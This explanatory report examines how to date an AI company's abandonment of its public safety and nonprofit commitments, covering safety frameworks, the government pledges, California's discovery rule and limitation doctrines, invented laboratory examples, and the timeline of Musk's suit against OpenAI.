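# When an AI company abandons its commitments: how the date is established and who could have noticed

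## What AI companies have promised, and what it means to abandon a promise

Since the mid-2010s, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made public promises about how they will build them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and described its research as free from financial obligations. Its competitors Anthropic, Google and xAI have promised, in different words, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to hold back any they cannot make safe. In this report, a commitment is any public statement by a company that it will or will not do something, whether or not a court could enforce it.

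Disputes over these commitments tend to follow the same pattern. A company says it will do something, and some years later it is not doing it. Critics say the company abandoned the promise long before and kept quiet about it. The company answers that it kept the promise, properly understood, or that it changed course openly. The date matters because a donor has a limited time to sue, an employee may want to object while objecting can still change something, and a regulator can act only on the information it receives. Each of them needs to know when the promise ended and when someone in their position could have noticed.

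### The main kinds of commitment

The oldest kind of promise concerns a company's purpose. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company that would try to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said its donors, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Peter Thiel, had committed a total of $1 billion. Such a purpose has no deadline or numerical target, so it is hard to say when a company stopped pursuing it.

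A promise of resources can be hard to check even when it gives an exact number. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Compute is the computing power used for training and research. The announcement didn't say how much the team would get each year, so the company could give it very little for three years and nearly everything in the fourth, and still keep the promise as worded. According to a source who spoke to Fortune (2024), the team itself never learnt how the promise was meant to be read.

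A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. At their core are "if-then commitments", in which the company names a capability in advance, tests new models for it, and applies safeguards if a model has it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model that could meaningfully help novices make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; its developer would respond with tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. A framework also has to cover the case where the safeguards are not ready. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause the scaling of its models or delay their deployment in that case, and its *Responsible Capability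 Scaling* described this commitment as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

Companies have also promised to publish their test results, usually in a model card or system card, which describes a model's testing, limits and safeguards. In its framework, OpenAI promises to release the scope of the testing and the reasoning behind its decision for major deployments (quoted in Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

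Finally there are pledges to governments. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out. They would:

- have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find flaws, a practice called red-teaming;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
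- protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model;
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- help users to recognise AI-generated audio and images;
- publish reports on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests;
- give priority to research on societal risks;
- build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The promise of public reports is the most useful one for dating a breach, since an outsider can see that a report is missing. But the White House text sets no deadline for reports. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research product weeks after the release, and whether that delay was a breach is arguable. The July text also covered only models more powerful than anything then released, so a company whose new model fell short of a competitor's best owed no report.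 According to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best when eight more companies signed in September. Apple joined in July 2024. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

In May 2024, sixteen organisations, including xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each of them to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable. In the extreme, the signatories undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not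 keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments.

### What a court can enforce

Some of these promises can have legal force. Money given to a charity for a specific purpose can form a charitable trust, and whoever holds that money has a legal duty to use it for that purpose. OpenAI's founding purpose, though vague, could end up before a court for this reason.

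The pledges to governments carry no penalty of their own, and Wang and colleagues note that the White House created no mechanism to monitor them. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, from the law firm Kelley Drye, nonetheless argues that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can enforce them. The agency may act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, including a promise to follow voluntary principles. It has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with two agreements on the transfer of European personal data. The states have nearly identical powers. The argument seems sound for specific promises, such as testing a model or publishing a report. It is harder to see how an agency would prove that a company had failed to "prioritize" a field of research.

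In January 2026, a California statute, SB 53, took effect. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

The remaining commitments depend on reputation, and OpenAI's promise of computing power is a fair example of how weak that constraint can be. OpenAI dissolved the team it had made the promise to in mid-2024, and senior safety researchers left. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that no accountability mechanism came into play. It also argues that competition weakens voluntary commitments, because rivals can undercut a company that spends money on safety.

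### Four ways a commitment ends

A company may abandon a commitment by breaking it while the text still stands, reinterpreting it to fit the company's conduct, changing the text, or letting a deadline pass without comment. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks these policies, similarly sorts recent cases into evading, ignoring and changing the rules. The distinction matters because each kind of abandonment leaves different evidence.

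Missed deadlines are the easiest broken commitments to put a date on. Anyone could see that xAI had published only a draft full of placeholders by February 2025 and did not produce a fuller framework until August. A plain breach is often much harder to date, because the conduct happens inside the company. Nobody outside OpenAI, for example, could count its safety team's processors.

When a company reinterprets a promise, its conduct may be entirely public while the parties argue about what the words mean. In 2019 OpenAI created a company with capped returns for investors and said that this would let it raise capital "while still serving our mission". In 2026 it called the wording of its own safety framework ambiguous after critics said that a new model required safeguards it lacked. More facts about the company's behaviour would not settle either case by themselves, because someone would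 still have to decide what the promise meant.

Readers who keep the old version of a document can see how its commitments have changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. A person who read only the company's own account of a revision could not have identified 64% of the material changes. That figure falls to 30% if the account only has to name the general class of commitment that changed. In one case, Google DeepMind had set a threshold at AI that accelerates research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 rates. The next version dropped the number and the years, while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". The percentages are approximate because language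 models did much of the classification and no second person checked it independently, but changes still leaned towards weakening when other models repeated a sample of the work.

SB 53 allows a company to revise its framework to promise less. If the revision is material, the company must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days, but it need not list what it changed.

### When a revision is not an abandonment

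There is a good case against treating every such change as a betrayal. The first frameworks set rules for systems that nobody had built. Anthropic acknowledged this in version 1.0 of its policy, where it wrote of "building the airplane while flying it" and put off defining the higher safety levels because definitions written then would almost certainly not last. Some rules written under those conditions will turn out to be wrong, and holding a company to them would make nobody safer. Stelling and colleagues, who are critical of the frameworks, allow that a revision may correct a badly calibrated commitment, or may change only what the company says in public and not what it does internally.

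Some commitments also allowed for later changes. Under the Seoul text, the signatories' "approaches" to its outcomes "may evolve", so long as they explain the changes and their reasons in public updates. This clause covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including the fourth, which contains the undertaking not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model. On a literal reading, a signatory could drop even that undertaking, provided it said so publicly and gave reasons. But a signatory that loosens its approach without telling anyone has broken the amendment clause.

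A case is hardest to judge when a company explains itself but still gives up its central promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded assessment by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". A defender can reply that if four rivals reached the same conclusion, the original pledge was probably unworkable for any one of them alone. But a promise to pause only constrains a company when it would lose something by pausing, so a company that withdraws the promise to avoid that loss has withdrawn it in the situation it was meant for. Timing helps to distinguish a reasonable revision from an abandoned promise. A threshold rewritten shortly before a release deserves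 more suspicion than one rewritten a year before any model comes near it, which looks like learning.

### Four dates

Asking when a company abandoned a commitment runs together four different days:

- The decision date is the day the company's leaders privately resolved to depart from the commitment.
- The breach date is the day the company first acted contrary to it, or let its deadline pass.
- The disclosure date is the day evidence of the departure became available outside the company.
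- The notice date is the day a reasonable person with a given observer's access should have suspected the departure. It differs from one observer to the next.

Take an invented laboratory, Larkfield, which lives on donations.

| When | What happens at Larkfield | Which date this is |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | It promises in public to spend a tenth of its computing power each year on safety research | |
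| June 2021 | Its executives agree in private to let the share shrink | Decision date |
| January 2022 | The new budget gives safety research 3% | Breach date |
| April 2022 | A safety researcher, after several refused requests for machines, sees the budget | Notice date for the employee |
| October 2023 | Donors receive a confidential report that breaks down the spending | Disclosure date, and notice date for the donor |
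| February 2024 | The same figures reach a state regulator in an annual filing | Notice date for the regulator |
| May 2025 | A newspaper prints them | Notice date for its readers |

The newspaper article appeared almost four years after the decision, and the researcher could have known eighteen months before any donor. If the law allowed three years from the breach to bring a claim, the deadline would have passed in January 2025, before the article was published.

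People can agree on every line of this table and still disagree about the dates. Suppose that a researcher who left Larkfield in December 2022 wrote online that the safety team never had enough machines. If that post counts as evidence that Larkfield had departed from its commitment, the disclosure date becomes ten months earlier. The donor's notice date also becomes earlier if a reasonable donor would read such posts and if one complaint from a former employee should prompt a question. There may be no decision date, because the safety team's share of Larkfield's machines could have shrunk each quarter as paying customers needed more, without anyone deciding to abandon the commitment.

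A company's silence is weak evidence that it broke a commitment unless it had promised to disclose what it was doing. Wang and colleagues make this point about the White House commitments. Except for public reporting, the companies never promised to show how they were meeting them, so a company may be securing its model weights as promised without publishing anything about it.

### Leading indicators

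A leading indicator is an observable change that tends to come before a company openly breaks or withdraws a commitment. It is useful only if someone who could act on it can see it early enough to do so. At Larkfield, the refused requests for machines came early, but only staff could see them. A useful indicator must also be rare at companies that keep their word, which is the test people most easily forget.

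Suppose, for example, that five of twenty companies will abandon a commitment, and that a certain warning sign appears at four of those five. If the sign also appears at three of the fifteen companies that keep their commitments, then four of the seven companies showing it, or 57%, will abandon one. If it appears at twelve of the fifteen, the figure is four of sixteen, or 25%. That is the same as the rate among all twenty companies, so the sign would not help predict which ones will abandon a commitment.

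Possible warning signs include the departure of senior safety staff, late system cards, and the spread of phrases such as "may consider" through a framework. But senior people leave companies for many reasons, and a count of departures means little without the count from comparable firms that kept their promises. Unannounced edits are hard to interpret for the same reason. Zhu had no comparison group, so could not determine whether 64% is high for documents of this kind, and drew no conclusion about motive. An edit that removes a commitment is also often the abandonment itself, and then it comes too late to serve as a warning.

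The test of rarity is hard to apply because there are so few companies. Only twelve had published frameworks by the end of 2025, and when four of the most prominent weaken the same pledge to pause, few others are left to compare them with.

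## The discovery rule: when the law says a person should have noticed

In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jurors did not decide whether the company had broken its promise, Fortune reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). They applied California's rules on late claims, which the state's courts developed in cases about drugs, surgical staplers and photocopiers.

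### Why claims expire

A limitations period is the time the law allows for bringing a claim. Once it ends, the claim fails whatever its merits. The Supreme Court of California has said that such deadlines eventually free people from old disputes, guard against the loss of evidence as memories fade and papers go missing, and encourage claimants to sue promptly. Judges weigh these reasons against their preference for deciding cases on the merits. The length of the period depends on the claim. A claimant has three years to sue for fraud (Jarchi 2023, *Unwinding the statute-of-limitations clock*), and the state's attorney general has ten to enforce a charitable trust.

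The period starts at accrual, when the claim comes into being. By default, a claim accrues once someone has done wrong, someone has suffered harm, and the wrong has caused the harm, whether or not the claimant knows it. That is why the three years at Larkfield ran from the budget.

The discovery rule instead delays accrual until the claimant knew, or should have suspected, that a wrong had caused harm. Claimants should have suspected this if they had inquiry notice, meaning they knew enough facts that a reasonable person would have investigated. The law then treats them as knowing whatever an investigation would have found, even if they never investigated.

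### Jolly v. Eli Lilly: suspicion is enough

Christine Jolly learned in 1972 that her mother had taken DES, a synthetic oestrogen, while pregnant with her. Doctors found a precancerous condition that year, and in 1978 she had a hysterectomy to remove a malignancy. She tried for years to find out who had made the drug. The prescribing doctor had died, the pharmacist could not recall the brand, and hundreds of companies had made DES from the same formula. By 1978 she knew that other women were suing manufacturers, but she believed she had no case unless she could name the company that had made her mother's DES.

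In March 1980 the state's supreme court decided *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which allowed a woman in this position to sue the companies that had held a substantial share of the market. Jolly sued almost a year later, arguing that the one-year limitations period had started with *Sindell*.

In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1988), Justice Panelli wrote for a unanimous court that Jolly had sued too late. A lower court had held that the limitations period begins only when a claimant knows facts showing wrongful conduct. Panelli thought this went too far, and held that the period begins once a claimant suspects, or should suspect, that someone has wronged her. From then on, "she cannot wait for the facts to find her". She can gather proof later, in pretrial discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions. Jolly herself had said that in 1978 she felt someone had wronged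 her and wanted to make a claim.

Waiting did not help her, because she had learned no new facts between 1978 and 1980. *Sindell* changed only the legal significance of what she already knew. She replied that she would have lost under the law before *Sindell*, an argument Panelli said had "some persuasive force". The court accepted that its answer could be harsh. But it reasoned that the law changes because people sue despite unfavourable precedents, and that litigation would never end if every new precedent revived old claims.

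One of the opinion's examples is closer to a dispute over a promise. In *Miller v. Bechtel* (1983), a woman doubted her husband's valuation of his company stock when she signed their divorce settlement, but neither she nor her lawyer looked into it properly. Years later the stock sold for far more than his valuation, and she sued soon afterwards. The court held that her early doubt had put her on inquiry notice. Chief Justice Bird dissented, arguing that a mere suspicion should not start the limitations period.

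The notice date is not quite settled even in a case this well documented. The court put Jolly's suspicion at "no later than 1978", but when it described the case again in 2005, it said the limitations period had begun in 1972, when she first connected her condition with the drug. The difference did not change the outcome for Jolly, but six years would decide the case for many claimants.

### Fox v. Ethicon: what an investigation would have missed

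Brandi Fox had gastric bypass surgery in April 1999, and fluid leaked from a stapled closure in her intestine. She sued the surgeon and the hospital in June 2000. In August 2001 the surgeon testified that he had used an Ethicon stapler and had known such staplers to cause leaks before. Fox added Ethicon to her suit that November, two and a half years after the operation, although the time limit for suing was one year.

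The trial judge dismissed the new claim, reasoning that a patient who suspects one party of wrongdoing must sue every responsible party before the same deadline. The Supreme Court of California rejected that reasoning in *Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery* (2005). If a reasonable investigation would have revealed one kind of wrong but not another, the time limit for suing over the second starts only when an investigation would have revealed it. Not knowing who committed the wrong still does not delay the time limit, so Jolly would have lost under this rule too.

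In reaching its decision, the court had to assume that Fox's account was true, and it expressed no opinion on whether she could prove it. A claimant who relies on the rule must state when and how she discovered the wrong and why diligence would not have uncovered it sooner.

*Fox* helps someone who notices one departure from an AI company's promises while another stays hidden. A donor may know that a laboratory has stopped publishing its research but have no way to learn that it has also diverted restricted gifts. The rule also applies to breaches of contract that happen out of sight. In a case Jarchi describes, a television station was accused of erasing tapes it had agreed to keep. Only the station had access to the tapes, so whether the other party should have found out sooner was a question for trial.

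### The test a jury applies

California judges read juries a standard instruction on late discovery, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 455. Statute of Limitations* (2025). It works in steps:

1. The court counts back from the filing date by the length of the limitations period. For a suit filed on 31 August 2009 with a two-year period, the cut-off is 31 August 2007.
2. The defendant must prove that the claimed harm occurred before the cut-off. If it fails, the suit is on time.
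3. If the defendant succeeds, the claimant must prove that before the cut-off they had not discovered the wrong, and knew of no facts that would have made a reasonable person suspect it.
4. A claimant who did have cause for suspicion can use the alternative from *Fox*. They must prove that they had not discovered the factual basis of the claim and that a reasonable and diligent investigation would not have disclosed it.

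The burden of proof therefore shifts from the defendant, who must prove when the harm occurred, to the claimant, who must prove what a reasonable person would have suspected. Whoever has the burden loses the point if the evidence is evenly balanced. A jury normally decides both questions, and a judge decides either one only when the undisputed facts allow a single conclusion.

The limitations period starts when the claimant suspects wrongdoing or when a reasonable person would have, whichever comes first. This disadvantages vigilant people, because a donor who becomes suspicious of a company unusually early also has to sue earlier.

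### When a company changes by degrees

Jolly and Fox each involved an injury with a date. A company may instead drift away from its purpose in twenty small steps over six years. Several other doctrines then offer competing ways to decide when the limitations period starts, and the fullest account of two of them comes from a dispute over photocopiers.

Jamshid Aryeh, who ran a copy shop, leased two copiers from Canon and paid extra for copies above a monthly allowance. He noticed early on that Canon was billing him for test copies its technicians ran. He counted at least 5,028 test copies over 17 visits between February 2002 and November 2004. He sued in January 2008 under a law with a four-year limit for filing suit, so under the default rule he was about two years late.

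Aryeh could not rely on the continuing violation doctrine, which treats a series of acts as a single wrong and starts the limitations period at the last of them. The doctrine is for small harms that may not justify a suit one by one, or that reveal a pattern only as they accumulate. In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), the Supreme Court of California found that each overcharge was a complete wrong in itself, and that Aryeh had recognised the overcharging as a wrong in 2002. A donor who recognised an early step in a company's drift from its mission as a wrong that could have supported a suit would also be unable to use the doctrine, even though it seems to fit that kind of drift. It is also uncertain whether the doctrine applies to a charity's change of purpose, because the court's examples came from employment and debt collection.

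Aryeh had more success with continuous accrual, the rule that each breach of a recurring duty has its own limitations period. Canon owed him a fair bill every month, so he could sue over charges from the four years before his suit, but not earlier ones. A promise to publish a report with every major model creates a similar recurring duty. If a court accepted the comparison, a claimant could sue over the recent missing reports but not the old ones.

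A promise to remain a nonprofit is harder to fit into this scheme. A restructuring happens once, and California courts do not restart the limitations period just because a completed act still has effects. Canon argued that any deception had also happened once, when Aryeh signed the leases. The Supreme Court of California said it might have agreed if he had alleged only a single fraud at the outset. A donor who says the founders never meant their promise is making a similar allegation, and would have to rely on the discovery rule instead.

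Fraudulent concealment pauses the limitations period when the defendant's own deception caused the delay in suing. According to Jarchi, the pause lasts until the claimant discovers the fraud or has inquiry notice of it. The date of the company's decision therefore matters legally, though an outsider can rarely establish it. Leaders who assure donors that the mission is unchanged may be honest if they only later decide to abandon it, but the assurance is evidence of concealment if they had already decided. Under a related doctrine, estoppel, claimants may proceed with a late suit if, among other things, they relied on words or conduct by the defendant that made them think suing was unnecessary (Judicial Council of California, *CACI No. 456. Defendant Estopped From Asserting Statute of Limitations Defense*, 2025).

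Claimants are also entitled to trust a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to act in another's interest, such as a trustee, so facts that would make them suspicious of a stranger may not require them to investigate. This would excuse a donor for overlooking ambiguous early steps, though probably not plain ones. In *Choi v. Sagemark*, as described by the law firm FMG Law, clients of financial advisers had enough facts to investigate by September 2007, and their continuing relationship with the advisers did not delay the limitation period after that. A donor may not be able to use this argument at all, because a charity's directors owe their duties mainly to the charity and its purpose, and the donor would have to show a relationship of trust with them personally.

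Unlike these doctrines, which can all help a late claimant, laches works against one. It lets a court refuse an equitable remedy, such as an order to undo a transaction, to someone who delayed unreasonably and whose delay harmed the other side. It has no fixed time limit. Courthouse News reports that OpenAI accused Musk of unreasonable delay and also argued that the limitations period had expired. When a company departs from its mission slowly, the harm from delay grows every year as investors buy shares and employees take jobs under the new arrangements. A court may become unwilling to reverse those arrangements well before it would refuse to award money.

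### Whether press coverage counts

When a well-known company abandons a commitment, the newspapers usually report it, so a defendant will argue that everyone knew. California's appeal courts have been sceptical of this argument. Paula Nelson took the diet drug Redux for about a month in 1997. The manufacturers withdrew it that September over reports of heart damage, amid national news coverage and letters to some 450,000 doctors and pharmacists. Nelson said she knew nothing of the danger until she saw a lawyer's television advertisement in 2002, and she sued in 2003. In *Nelson v. Indevus Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2006), Justice Armstrong held that she had no duty to follow the news. The reasonable person in the test must start from the facts the claimant actually had.

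The same reasoning applied to patients of a University of California fertility clinic whose doctors had allegedly stolen their eggs. The university pointed to 93 newspaper articles and seven press releases, most of them more than five years old when the patients sued. In *Unruh-Haxton v. Regents of University of California* (2008), Justice O'Leary held that publicity alone had not started the limitations period. Some of the patients had seen the stories, but their claims against the university could also proceed because it had publicly promised to contact every victim and had not contacted them.

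Coverage that a claimant has read is treated differently. Residents near a Boeing site lost a contamination case in 1999. Their complaint acknowledged that newspapers had covered the pollution but did not explain why the residents had learned nothing from the coverage. The state legislature then passed a statute for injuries from toxic substances, under which media reports "do not, in and of themselves," give a reasonable person inquiry notice. There is good reason for this unusual protection, because a report that a chemical is dangerous does not show readers that it has made them ill. Donors who read that a charity has sold its research learn of the very act they would complain of, and the statute does not cover them.

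Old press reports can count against a claimant who never read them if the claimant had some other reason for suspicion, because an investigation would have found the reports. Panelli used them against Jolly on that basis.

### One promise, three possible notice dates

Suppose a donor named Reyes gives $5 million in March 2018 to Coldbrook, an invented nonprofit laboratory that promises to publish all its research. In June 2020 Coldbrook holds back two papers and opens a subsidiary to sell software. Reyes reads about both decisions in its newsletter and writes to ask for an explanation. In February 2021 the director replies that the papers are awaiting a security review and that the promise stands. In May 2023 Coldbrook sells one company exclusive rights to everything it produces. Reyes sues in April 2025, and the limitations period is three years.

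| Event that gave Reyes notice | Period ends | Suit in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld papers and subsidiary, June 2020 | June 2023 | 22 months late |
| Director's reply, February 2021 | February 2024 | 14 months late |
| Sale of exclusive rights, May 2023 | May 2026 | 13 months to spare |

Coldbrook will argue that the clock started in 2020, when it held back two papers after promising to publish everything. It can also use Reyes's letter as evidence that she was suspicious. Reyes will answer that Coldbrook had delayed the papers rather than refused to publish them, and that she had asked a question without yet concluding that anyone did wrong. If the jury sides with Coldbrook, her deadline fell a month after the sale, so she had only weeks to sue once it was unmistakable that Coldbrook had departed from its promise.

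The 2021 reply can help either side. A full and plausible answer would have satisfied a reasonable donor and left her without notice until the sale. If the director ignored her question about the subsidiary, a reasonable donor would have investigated further, and the jury must then decide what she would have found. If Coldbrook was already negotiating the sale in secret, the reply was misleading and Reyes can plead concealment. If negotiations had not begun, an investigation in 2021 could not have uncovered the sale, although it might have shown that the two papers were never going to appear.

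Reyes can also avoid the discovery rule by limiting her claim to the sale. The sale took place in 2023, so Coldbrook cannot prove that the harm occurred before the April 2022 cut-off. But she would have to give up her claims about the papers and the subsidiary. Coldbrook will reply that the sale only completed a departure that began in 2020, and the jury will have to decide what the 2018 promise covered.

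### Suing on a suspicion

If Reyes had sued in the summer of 2020, she could have shown a judge only two late papers and a subsidiary. Under *Jolly*, she would have had to find the rest. Yet in *Fox* the same court warned that a claimant who files without any factual support risks sanctions, and that it would be bad policy to make people sue before the evidence points to a claim. The three-year limitations period somewhat eases this conflict by giving claimants a fair amount of time to investigate. A claimant can also ask the other side to sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the limitations period while they talk.

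Even so, the rule favours a company that changes slowly. Its first steps are the easiest to explain away, and they can start the limitation period when few supporters would want to sue. The company can easily reassure them, and a director's letter would read much the same whether or not the director was honest. But there is a strong argument for the rule when a company's value is rising fast. Without it, a donor could stay silent for years, see whether the venture made money, and object only if it did.

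A donor in Reyes's position should still write the letter, because it is good evidence of diligence. But it is also evidence that the donor suspected something, so it is safest to count the three years from the event that prompted the letter, regardless of the reply.

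## Musk v. Altman: a donor who sued too late

A real jury considered a problem like Reyes's in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, paid for much of its early work and left its board in February 2018. In August 2024 he sued Sam Altman, its chief executive, Greg Brockman, its president, and OpenAI itself, alleging that they had turned a charity into a business. He had watched much of this happen, and Altman had emailed him drafts of some of the plans. The outcome of the trial depended on which of these events should have made him act.

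### The gifts and the claims

The fullest public account of the facts is a January 2026 ruling by the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, which FindLaw published as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She put Musk's gifts at approximately $38 million. He gave $5 million a quarter during 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for OpenAI's office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. Just under $10 million of the rent money, about a quarter of everything he gave, came after he had left the board. Fortune (2025) printed his lawyer's higher figure of about $45 million, and The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* gives about $44 million. OpenAI's (2025) motion to end the case before trial says all its donors together gave about $133.2 million from 2016 to 2020, so Musk supplied more than a quarter.

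Musk and his AI company, xAI, began with 26 claims. The judge dismissed many of them and postponed the antitrust claims to a second phase. Two of the surviving claims were for fraud, alleging that Altman and Brockman had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit without meaning it. In January 2026 she found enough evidence to send these to a jury, but Musk then proposed dropping them, and she dismissed them on 24 April, three days before jury selection, Reuters reported. He said this would streamline the case and keep it focused on OpenAI's charitable mission. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026) points out that the fraud claims had also lost much of their value to him, because he no longer wanted compensation for himself and the judge had ruled that without it he could not seek punitive damages.

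Three claims reached the jury. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and the nonprofit of breaching a charitable trust. He accused them and OpenAI's for-profit company of unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit they had no right to. And he accused Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, of aiding the breach.

OpenAI disputed that a donor in Musk's position could sue. He had given first through another charity, YC.org, and later through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gives up ownership of the money and keeps only the right to recommend where it goes. OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore given up any legal interest in the money before OpenAI received it, and that in California a donor may sue only if the property could revert to the donor. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed on both points. She reasoned that a person who creates a charitable trust has a special interest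 in its performance, and that barring everyone who gives through an intermediary would make many charitable trusts harder to enforce. OpenAI maintained that no California court had gone that far, and a higher court could still agree with OpenAI.

It was harder to say whether Musk had created a trust. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create one. Musk testified that he gave his money on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that it be open source, meaning it would publish its technology for anyone to use. He had no written contract. When the judge asked why not, his lawyer said the relationship with Altman was "built on trust", according to Fortune. OpenAI replied that its tax filings reported no restricted gifts. In March 2025 the judge called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*,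 and ten months later she left the question for the jury.

### Counting back from August 2024

Musk filed his suit on 5 August 2024. A claim failed if he knew, or should have known, before its cut-off date that he could bring it. The judge told the jury to apply a three-year limitations period to the charitable trust claim, so its cut-off was 5 August 2021. She gave the unjust enrichment claim two years, because Musk had based it on an implied agreement, so its cut-off was 5 August 2022. Musk added Microsoft as a defendant on 14 November 2024, which puts the three-year cut-off at 14 November 2021. Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans*, an analysis of the trial and the jury instructions, gives that date in one passage but 2022 in another, which does not fit a three-year period.

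Musk had first sued in state court on 29 February 2024, but he withdrew that case on 11 June, the day before a hearing on whether it stated a valid claim. The jury therefore counted back from the August filing. The possible starting points for the charitable trust claim are as follows.

| Event that might have given Musk notice | Three years end | Suit of 5 August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| He suspects his co-founders, September 2017 | September 2020 | Almost four years late |
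| Altman sends him terms for a for-profit company, August 2018 | August 2021 | Almost three years late |
| OpenAI announces the company, March 2019 | March 2022 | Almost 29 months late |
| Microsoft invests $1 billion, July 2019 | July 2022 | About two years late |
| He tweets that Microsoft has captured OpenAI, September 2020 | September 2023 | More than ten months late |
| Microsoft invests $2 billion, March 2021 | March 2024 | About five months late |
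| Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion, January 2023 | January 2026 | About 17 months to spare |

Musk could win only if none of the first six events had put him on notice. He had filed the state case just within three years of the March 2021 investment, though too late for the earlier events, so withdrawing it may have weakened his position.

### The 2017 emails and Brockman's journal

By 2017 the founders had concluded that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most work, would cost more than donors would give, and they discussed several new structures. Brockman, Altman and Ilya Sutskever, the fourth founder, seemed to favour a for-profit affiliate, while Musk suggested that OpenAI attach itself to his car company, Tesla. On 20 September 2017 Musk lost patience and told the others either to leave and do something on their own or to continue with OpenAI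 as a nonprofit. Until they committed to staying, he wrote, he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup".

Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, whom the January ruling describes as both an OpenAI board member and an employee of Musk's.

This exchange gave the defence its earliest date. Musk testified that in 2017 he had started to suspect a swindle and had stopped his quarterly payments, and under *Jolly* a suspicion is enough to start the limitations period. But he also testified that he had agreed to go on funding OpenAI once he understood that it would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI replied that he had stopped the large payments in August 2017, before anyone gave the assurances he said he relied on. This weakens his claim that the assurances misled him into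 giving, but it does little to show that he stayed suspicious. He paid another $10 million in rent for OpenAI, which someone who believed it was swindling him would be unlikely to do. The judge thought reasonable jurors could differ about 2017, and it seems the weakest of the defence's dates.

The suit also revealed Brockman's private notes, which Musk's side called a diary. In September 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November, after a meeting about OpenAI's future, he wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that the founders "truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a public purpose, and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him.

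Gonzalez Rogers said a jury could read these notes as a sign that Brockman intended to deceive. They may also mean that he had not made up his mind, since a few days later he wrote only that "maybe we should flip to a for profit". The November entries came after the September assurances, which may have been honest when Brockman and Altman gave them. The entries cast more doubt on Brockman's statement to Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit.

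Brockman's notes are evidence of when OpenAI's leaders decided to change course, but they could not have put Musk on notice, because he saw them only through the lawsuit. They would have mattered most to the fraud claims, which depended on what the founders intended. At trial Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Brockman about the "morally bankrupt" entry, but after April no claim required the jury to decide whether Brockman had lied.

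### The capped-profit company

Musk resigned from the board in February 2018 and agreed to "continue to donate and advise". A few weeks later, Altman told Microsoft about a plan for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He added that he could not imagine they had funded an open research effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

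Musk, the largest of those donors, heard about the plans within months. On 31 August 2018 Altman sent him draft terms for OpenAI LP, a for-profit company in which investors could earn a return, and on 6 March 2019 a draft of the public announcement. He replied to neither. OpenAI announced the company on 11 March, saying that the mission would come first and that investors and employees would receive a "capped return", which for the first investors was limited to 100 times what they had put in. The same day, after seeing press coverage, Musk asked Altman to be "explicit that I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm".

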